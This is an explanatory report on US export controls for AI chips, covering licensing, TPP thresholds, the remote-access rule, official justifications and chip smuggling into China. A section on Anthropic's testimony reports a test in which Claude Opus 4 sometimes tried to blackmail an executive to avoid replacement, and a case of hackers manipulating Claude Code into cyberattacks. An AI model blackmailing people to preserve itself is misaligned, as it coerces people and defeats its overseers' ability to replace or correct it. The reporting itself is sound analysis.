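# US Export Controls on AI Chips and the Governance of AI Safety

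## What do the US controls cover, and what counts as safety-oriented governance?

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before exporting the most powerful AI processors to China and a number of other countries. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Training a large AI model and running it for users takes a great deal of processing, known as compute, most of which comes from specialised processors called AI accelerators or AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and the H200. In November 2026 the government extended the controls from chip sales to remote chip rental. Earlier that year, it had also used export law for a few weeks to restrict access to two models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer.

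American officials mostly defend the export controls as a way to protect national security and stay ahead of China. Safety-oriented governance addresses accidents, AI systems that escape their operators' control, and catastrophic misuse such as help with biological weapons, whichever country the developer comes from. Both kinds of policy affect the same few companies and often the same chips. People who care about AI safety disagree over whether controls designed for competition with China make safety rules easier or harder to adopt.

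### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It publishes its rules in the Export Administration Regulations and keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence, meaning permission for a particular transaction, to export a listed item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this rule, the controls would miss most AI chips, because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan.

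An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending partly on the policy BIS applies when it reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no stated leaning. The October 2023 rules used both presumptions for the same chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Applications for countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), including China, met a presumption of denial, as did applications for Macau, which is not in that group. Applications for other countries on the control list, such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, met a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had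 its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the calculation. It starts from the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, the arithmetic that neural networks repeat most. Doubling that rate gives operations per second, and the last factor is the length in bits of the numbers involved:

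TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second or about 990 trillion sixteen-bit ones. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, but the formula multiplies speed by bit length, so the score does not depend much on which number format the manufacturer advertises. TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it clearly better for some AI work.

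### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. Becher (2025) writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the intent was to keep that processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, parts for supercomputers, and the help that American citizens and companies could give to such projects abroad. It covered chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the connection without slowing the processor.

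BIS closed that gap a year later. The October 2023 rules dropped the interconnect bandwidth criterion and covered any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density (processing power relative to chip size). The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had also seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through third countries. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to dozens more destinations and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

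In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the tier, the quantity and the buyer's security. One exception let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also set baseline security obligations for data centres that wanted standing approval, and it controlled AI models themselves for the first time. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the new category for closed model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The category excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use.

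Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from chipmakers and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts, if any, still reflected the government's position.

Policy on individual chips also changed repeatedly in the same period. Nvidia had designed a weaker processor, the H20, to comply with the limits on exports to China. The administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. News emerged in August that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, a kind of charge that Becher calls unprecedented.

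The next chip the US allowed to be sold to China was far stronger. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into regulation on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to that level, provided the exporter could certify a long list of facts.

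Several of the certifications protect American buyers. They require that there be enough of the product in the United States, that exports not delay American orders, and that production for China not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

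The remaining conditions concern the chip and its buyer. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. It confirms the chip's technical specifications, including the memory and interconnect figures that TPP leaves out (Mondaq, 2026). Nobody tests an AI model at this stage. The exporter must also carry out know-your-customer checks to find out who the customer is, who owns it and who will use the product. It must submit the customer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users, name any remote users in eight places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and describe the site's physical security. If the customer sells AI as a service, the exporter must verify a commitment against undisclosed transfers of model weights.

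Trump's 25 percent took the form of an import tariff. It applies to chips within two narrow bands of TPP and memory speed, which include the H200 and the MI325X, and it exempts chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centres, research and start-ups. The tariff applies even to chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers, because the testing condition requires them to enter the United States, and the tariff is due on entry.

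### The Remote Access Rule

All of these rules applied to physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user, so the service itself fell outside the regulations. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centres serving China, with smuggling probably accounting for some of it.

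The government's answer is an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), which means it took effect while the agency was still collecting comments. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a rule on "super intelligence" chips, its term for the same AI processors, and it came into force on 19 November. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that his exit had increased worries about Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Unusually, the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

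The core of the controls is a new section, 744.24, in the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter of advanced chips or servers must work through it roughly as follows.

The section covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, since a chip installed domestically has not left the country. It therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents compute in Texas.

The next question is whether any of the data centre's customers has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 embargoed countries. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese. Indirect service counts too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in the rule's preamble about data centres whose customer is not Chinese but is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

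Then the exporter has to add up the compute. A licence is necessary if the data centre provides, or will provide, such customers with access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned. Dividing that by an H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay below the line and 758 cross it. National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
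|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low threshold. Five racks of current equipment are a modest installation, and the number is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a single customer import each year without a licence. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the AI Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to a customer in a year, while the new threshold counts compute made available to Chinese and other covered companies, regardless of when the chips arrived.

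The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources and workloads as one system. A digital link is enough. Suppose an operator in Japan rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company at one site, for 11,082,400 TPP, which requires no licence. If it then rents the same company 100 more at a second site that runs as part of the same cloud, the total rises to 12,665,600, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises firms with several sites to consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

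All this depends on what the exporter knows, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. BIS expects the exporter to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. The rules also apply after the sale. If an operator buys chips to serve European customers and later switches them to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the switch as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation.

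Officials review applications case by case. The only exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users of a shop or social network. It applies only if the system does nothing else and creates no new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

Operators that were already serving Chinese customers on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", although the 12,000,000 threshold is the likely meaning, and that it does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

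Separately from the rental control, the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence regardless of use, because BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion there. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but the other law firms' summaries do not include the country among the new destinations. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured at foreign factories.

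The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review (2026) lists the rescinded parts as the country tiers, the control on model weights, and the programme of approved data centres with its security obligations. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

The restriction's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS maintains that part of it has existed since 2023, because the older rules covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, which BIS reads as always having included a data centre where such a company used more than half of the compute. It advises firms that understood the rules differently to report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's own guidance that computing services were not exports. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access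 and that Congress has not passed. A court could well ask why BIS wanted that power if, as it now claims, it already had it.

As of early December 2026 the rule stood as issued, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, dated 3 December 2026, describes no amendments. The comment period runs until about 19 January 2027, and changes could follow. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

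### What makes a rule safety-oriented

Safety-oriented governance means rules and agreements that aim to prevent accidents, loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI, whoever develops it. Such rules apply to a model because of what it can do, and developers are not exempt for being American.

Safety-oriented governance usually relies on a few instruments. In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside evaluator checks whether a model can, for instance, help a novice make a pathogen, break into computer systems or deceive the people supervising it. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, so that others can learn from it. Security requirements protect a model's weights from theft, because anyone who copies them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Compute thresholds identify the models that warrant this attention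 by the amount of computation used to train them. International limits, which so far are mostly proposals, would commit several states to the same restraints and give each some way to check on the others.

Some of these resemble parts of the chip rules. The AI Diffusion Rule covered the security of model weights, and the January 2026 rule deals with their transfer. Know-your-customer checks could in principle reveal a dangerous user as well as a Chinese one. But the resemblance can mislead, as it does with thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That figure is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas TPP is a rate, like the car's top speed. Chips totalling 12,000,000 TPP perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second, so they would need about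 154 days to reach the European figure, and considerably longer in practice because training never runs at a chip's full rated speed. The American threshold therefore covers clusters that could, given enough time, produce a model that European law treats as risky. But it applies only when the customer is Chinese or comes from another embargoed country, and it applies whether or not the customer is training such a model.

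Much of the argument over export controls goes wrong because people conflate a control's purpose, its official justification, and its effects.

A control's purpose shows mostly in its design. The January 2026 conditions on American supply put American customers first but do nothing to keep chips from the Chinese military, and the tariff raises money. The Remote Access Rule's exclusion for recommender systems suggests that the rule was meant to address the training and use of more general AI systems much more than online shopping.

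The justification is the reason officials give in public, and it can be narrower or broader than the design. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) refers to China's ability to modernise its military. Lawyers who read the same package of rules concluded that the main concern was to keep American leadership in AI. A policy has a competition framing when the argument for it rests on staying ahead of a rival country rather than on harm the technology could do in anyone's hands.

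A control's effects have to be judged from evidence, not from its purpose or justification. The early chip rules were supposed to deny China computing power, but one of their effects was to move some of that computing power to Malaysia. Similarly, a control that officials defend purely as a way to win could still slow down a careless developer, and one adopted for safety could push development to places where nobody tests anything.

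## Are the chip controls justified by competition, by security or by safety?

American officials have given several reasons for restricting AI chips, and the emphasis has changed with almost every rule. In 2022 the text of the rules focused on China's military and its surveillance of its own citizens. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the danger that advanced models could help non-state actors build weapons of mass destruction. Since then officials have written mostly about American leadership and selling American technology. The claim that competition is the main framing is therefore roughly right for the current rules, but less so for the earlier ones.

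### The reasons in the official texts

The October 2022 rule is largely about the Chinese military. BIS tied the new restrictions to "military modernization" and "human rights abuses". Its examples are designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, planning and logistics, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and tools to "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". The background section mentions China's plan to become the world leader in AI by 2030, but it does not present an American lead as something to protect.

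These reasons could have supported a rule that covered only military buyers. In the part about chipmaking equipment, BIS explained that China spends heavily on removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, a policy known as military-civil fusion, which makes it harder to tell what a product is for. That difficulty makes it easier to justify restricting a whole country. A country-wide control adopted for military reasons slows every Chinese AI company, just as one adopted for competitive reasons would.

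Three weeks before the rule, however, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, told a technology summit that the United States used to think it enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also said that technology restrictions had forced Russia's military to use chips from dishwashers, which showed that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. In a transcript from Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, an administration official said the speech was about "our overall approach to technology competition".

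The difference between the speech and the rule is smaller than it looks, because American export law treats leadership as part of national security. Under the Export Control Reform Act, national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. This passage appears in the preamble of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An official who wants to preserve a lead can therefore legitimately cite national security, so a reader can infer little about the reason for a chip rule from its use of that term.

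Of these texts, the AI Diffusion Rule comes closest to giving a safety reason. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction, and could also support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives protocols and troubleshooting advice, so that people without expertise could design and produce a weapon cheaply. It cited the Department of Homeland Security's view that the danger comes from "both state and non-state actors". That danger does not depend on China. But the rule lists only harms from people misusing a model and omits the risk of a model acting against its operators' wishes.

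The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mixes this concern with competitive ones. It warns of powerful AI "in the wrong hands", but it also says it is essential that the world's AI "runs on American rails" and promises that trusted companies can expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". Eighteen allies and partners faced no limits on chip purchases. The White House justified this by citing the foreign policy interests they share with the United States and the way they protect technology.

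The emphasis moved further under President Trump. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, notes that the plan has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, counts over 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The executive order behind the plan had called for a way to achieve American global dominance in AI. The plan has two aims for technology exports that can conflict: to stop adversaries from using American innovations, and to sell American hardware and services to every country willing to join an American-led alliance.

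Six months later the administration allowed H200 sales to China, and BIS justified the change by citing the same US lead that Sullivan had wanted to protect by restricting chips. The January 2026 rule refers to America's "technological superiority", and BIS found the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. But the rule's conditions were meant only to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, while Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead.

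Outside the text of the rule, officials gave commercial reasons for the policy. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said it would "support American jobs" and benefit manufacturing and taxpayers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

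None of these reasons easily explains one detail of the January rule. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm could get a licence for H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore. Fear of the Chinese military would justify stricter treatment in Shanghai, and a dangerous model is equally dangerous in both places. Perhaps BIS was thinking of the smuggling and diversion it had seen in third countries.

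The November 2026 press release for the Remote Access Rule is the vaguest of these texts. In it, BIS called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology". It promised to promote American technology worldwide while preventing uses that "threaten U.S. national security", but it named no specific threat and did not mention the Chinese military, surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. In AI safety research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and the main worry is that nobody could control it. BIS applied the term to chips and servers and did not mention loss of control, so a reader who knows the word from safety debates could easily mistake the release for a statement about AI safety.

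This reading is based on a few prominent texts. A systematic count of the reasons given in all rules, hearings and speeches since 2022 could show a different balance.

### Competition as a reason to sell and a reason to withhold

Both sides in the dispute over chip sales to China want the United States to win. They disagree about what winning requires.

According to Phenomenal World, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. The reasoning is roughly that AI developers write and tune their software for particular chips, so moving to another manufacturer's takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, improve its own, and Huawei earns less to spend on its next design. If the United States refuses to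 sell, Huawei gets a huge protected market, and Chinese chips may later compete with American ones in other countries.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this more crudely on CNBC. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. According to Phenomenal World, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led this camp, which sees the controls as largely ineffective and as a loss of earnings. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, took a milder position. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but did not want American companies to miss the chance to spread their technology around the world.

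The essay attributes the shift to commercial motives. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed selling China the best American hardware. A few months later, the administration again allowed sales of the weaker H20 and defended them as a way to make China dependent, though Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits. The dependence argument may still be right, but this history is a reason to ask whether it persuades people who don't sell chips.

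The competitive case for withholding chips is that selling them would relieve the one shortage that holds China back. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, argued to a Senate subcommittee that a country needs energy, talent and compute to build the best models, and that China lags meaningfully only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and American companies had perhaps a hundred times as many made as Chinese companies did.

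Chhabra also rejected the idea that China would let itself become dependent. He described its "dual circulation" strategy as an attempt to do without foreign supplies while making other countries rely on Chinese ones. On this view, Beijing will buy American chips only until its own industry catches up, and then crowd out American suppliers, as he believes it did in 5G telecommunications.

So far Beijing's behaviour fits his account better than Lutnick's. After the "addicted" remark, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20. The Information reported that when the H200 became available in January 2026, officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (cited in Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the chip,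 according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The US cannot make China dependent on chips that China refuses to buy. However, earlier American bans may have caused some of this wariness, and if China does not buy the chips, offering them does less harm than critics fear.

The two sides also seem to be thinking about different timescales. Developers' attachment to one company's chips brings benefits over many years, whereas a shortage of compute matters most in the next few. The sooner someone expects very powerful AI, the more reason they have to worry about compute rather than market share. Allowing exports of the H200 was a compromise between these positions, whether or not anyone planned it as one. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, Deccan Chronicle reports, so the administration had in effect returned to the policy of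 keeping a limited lead, which Sullivan rejected in 2022.

Justifying the controls by competition is risky for people who support them on safety grounds, because officials can reverse the controls as soon as they change their minds about how to compete. BIS opened H200 sales to China without claiming that the models China could train on the chips had become less dangerous.

### A test for each reason

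One way to tell a safety reason from a competitive one is to ask whether it would still apply if the buyer were an ally, and whether it would if the developer were American. A reason that applies in both cases concerns what the technology can do, while one that applies in neither concerns who has it.

| Reason for restricting chips | If the buyer were an ally | If the developer were American |
|---|---|---|
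| Use by China's military | No | No |
| Mass surveillance | Yes, if the ally would abuse it | Yes, if the developer served an abusive agency |
| Staying ahead of China | No | No, it favours more chips |
| Market share | No, it favours selling | No, it favours selling |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| AI that escapes its operators' control | Yes | Yes |

The test classifies reasons but doesn't rank them. Keeping chips from a hostile army is a serious reason even though it gets two "no" answers. Surveillance is hard to classify because the reason is general but was applied selectively. In 2022 BIS based its presumption of denial partly on promoting human rights "throughout the world", but it imposed the new licence requirement on chips going to China.

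The AI Diffusion Rule is harder to judge. Its warning about amateur weapon-makers gets two yes answers, yet the rule let 18 countries buy chips without limit. The warning and the exemption can be consistent, since even a general danger may be smaller where companies guard their chips and models well. Companies elsewhere could also qualify for large purchases by meeting security standards. But the standards the White House describes concern theft, diversion and trust, and a careless developer in an exempt country would have faced no limit on its purchases. A Chinese developer could not qualify however careful it was. A rule based only on the danger of the models would have given it a way to qualify.

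The second question is best judged by whether the government acts on the same reason at home under other laws. Export law mostly does not apply to domestic activity, and no chip export rule could stop an American developer from buying chips at home, so it would be unfair to count that against the rule. If officials fear that an AI model could teach an amateur to make a pathogen, for example, they should want American models tested for that too.

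### Anthropic's combined case

Anthropic argues that competition and safety both favour strict chip controls. Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, made this case to the House committee on China in June 2025. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025) calls winning the race "necessary but not sufficient", since America also has to get safety right. It describes AI as "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", meaning that AI, like weapons technology, is dangerous wherever it spreads.

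The competitive half of the argument is about political values. Clark told the committee that AI built in democracies will be better for humanity, and that AI built under an authoritarian government will reflect that government's authoritarianism whatever its builders want. The safety half is about misuse and accidents, and he supported it with test results.

Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in May 2025. R1-0528 refused to answer four of them, while Anthropic's two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. This supports Clark's claim that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards, although Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models still answered about half.

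Other results in the same testimony complicate his argument. On a set of tasks about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the DeepSeek model scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80, although DeepSeek's model did better on the hardest questions of one weapons test. The American model therefore had the more dangerous ability on the pathogen tasks, though it also had stronger safeguards. If those safeguards failed, or if a thief copied the model, the American lead would be the source of the danger. The case for controls therefore also depends on American developers keeping their safeguards working and their models secure as the models become more capable.

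Clark's example of an accident also involved an American model. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive to prevent its replacement. Models from every major AI developer behaved similarly when tested. Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

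The experiment shows a danger that is the same for every developer, so on its own it does not justify restricting only Chinese developers' access to chips. Better evidence is that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American developers, had not published a policy committing it to test its models for dangerous behaviour. Publishing a policy falls short of managing the problem, but it gives outsiders a commitment to check.

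Clark recommended stronger chip controls, more money for government testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially in intelligence. Only the testing clearly counts as a safety measure under the two questions above, because it would cover American as well as foreign models.

Chhabra's Senate testimony, five months later, is much more about competition. He repeated Sullivan's phrase "as large of a lead as possible", opposed H200 sales, and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control. Anthropic stands to benefit from the controls because they slow down its Chinese competitors. It has also accepted some cost. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in China, which Chhabra presented as putting national security ahead of near-term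 profit.

Chhabra's main example of danger was a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected that same month. Hackers that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign is strong evidence that AI can be misused but weak evidence for chip controls, because the hackers used a model that Anthropic was running and needed no advanced chips of their own. The fitting remedy is to limit who can use American models, which Chhabra also proposed.

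Chhabra also suggested that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI". Developers would test their models before release and publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Both practices would serve safety, and developers from any country could follow them. Chhabra expected the standards to also make allied countries prefer American models, since the leading Chinese developers did not usually publish this information. That would give American companies a commercial reason to be open about their testing. But if Chinese developers tested as carefully and published the results, American companies would lose this advantage, even though the standards would have succeeded as a safety measure.

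## How have the controls affected AI developers in China?

The controls have left Chinese AI developers with much less compute than their American competitors, but still enough to build strong models. In late 2026, their best models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year. Chinese developers have achieved this partly by using chips that the controls were meant to keep from them and partly by getting more out of weaker chips. American critics also credit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. It is much harder to establish how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

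### Stockpiles and weaker chips

The simplest way for Chinese companies to get around a ban is to buy chips before it starts. Nvidia sold the A100 openly in China until 2022, and companies there stocked up whenever they expected new restrictions, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). But a stockpile soon becomes less important because the world's AI compute is growing quickly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, a stockpile equal to a tenth of the world's AI compute in 2022 would be less than a thousandth of it four years later.

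Nvidia designed chips to fall just within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on one of these chips, the H800. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H800's successor, the H20, between its introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Epoch AI converts that to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would perform as many eight-bit operations per second.

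Gupta and colleagues studied what a developer could do with the H20. In November 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then among the best open-weight models, and said it had trained the model on H20s. The researchers checked the published code for evidence of which chips were used. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct memory link that Nvidia offers only on data-centre chips. These features did not identify the specific chip, so the claim that it was the H20 rests on Tencent's statement.

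Tencent used several methods to save compute and memory. It trained a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. It also used shorter numbers for much of the arithmetic and split the model across many chips so that each stored only a fraction. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software could defeat a control based on hardware thresholds. They put the H20 at three quarters of an H100's performance, but its TPP is only 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. The H20's main strength is memory. Tencent showed that a Chinese company could train a good model on permitted chips, but it probably needed far more of them, or more time, than a competitor with H100s.

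### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these came from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave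 a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower but well within the same range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

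SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, reported a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug et al., 2026) first published the number and specified that it excluded the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated it three weeks later, on 4 December 2026. SemiAnalysis also claimed that the Commerce Department agreed with its assessment but offered no evidence, as Thomas noted in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit*.

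SemiAnalysis gave its estimate in gigawatts, so the number of chips depends on which equipment's power it counted. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides by the chips' own rated power and gets 1.5 million if they were all B200s, or about 2.1 million if they were all H200s. But 1.5 million B200s would have as much computing power as about 3.4 million H100s. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 4.6 million for all the compute available to China, including chips rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report, attributes that estimate to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis may have included the power drawn by servers and cooling, which would mean fewer chips. If it didn't, one of the estimates is badly wrong.

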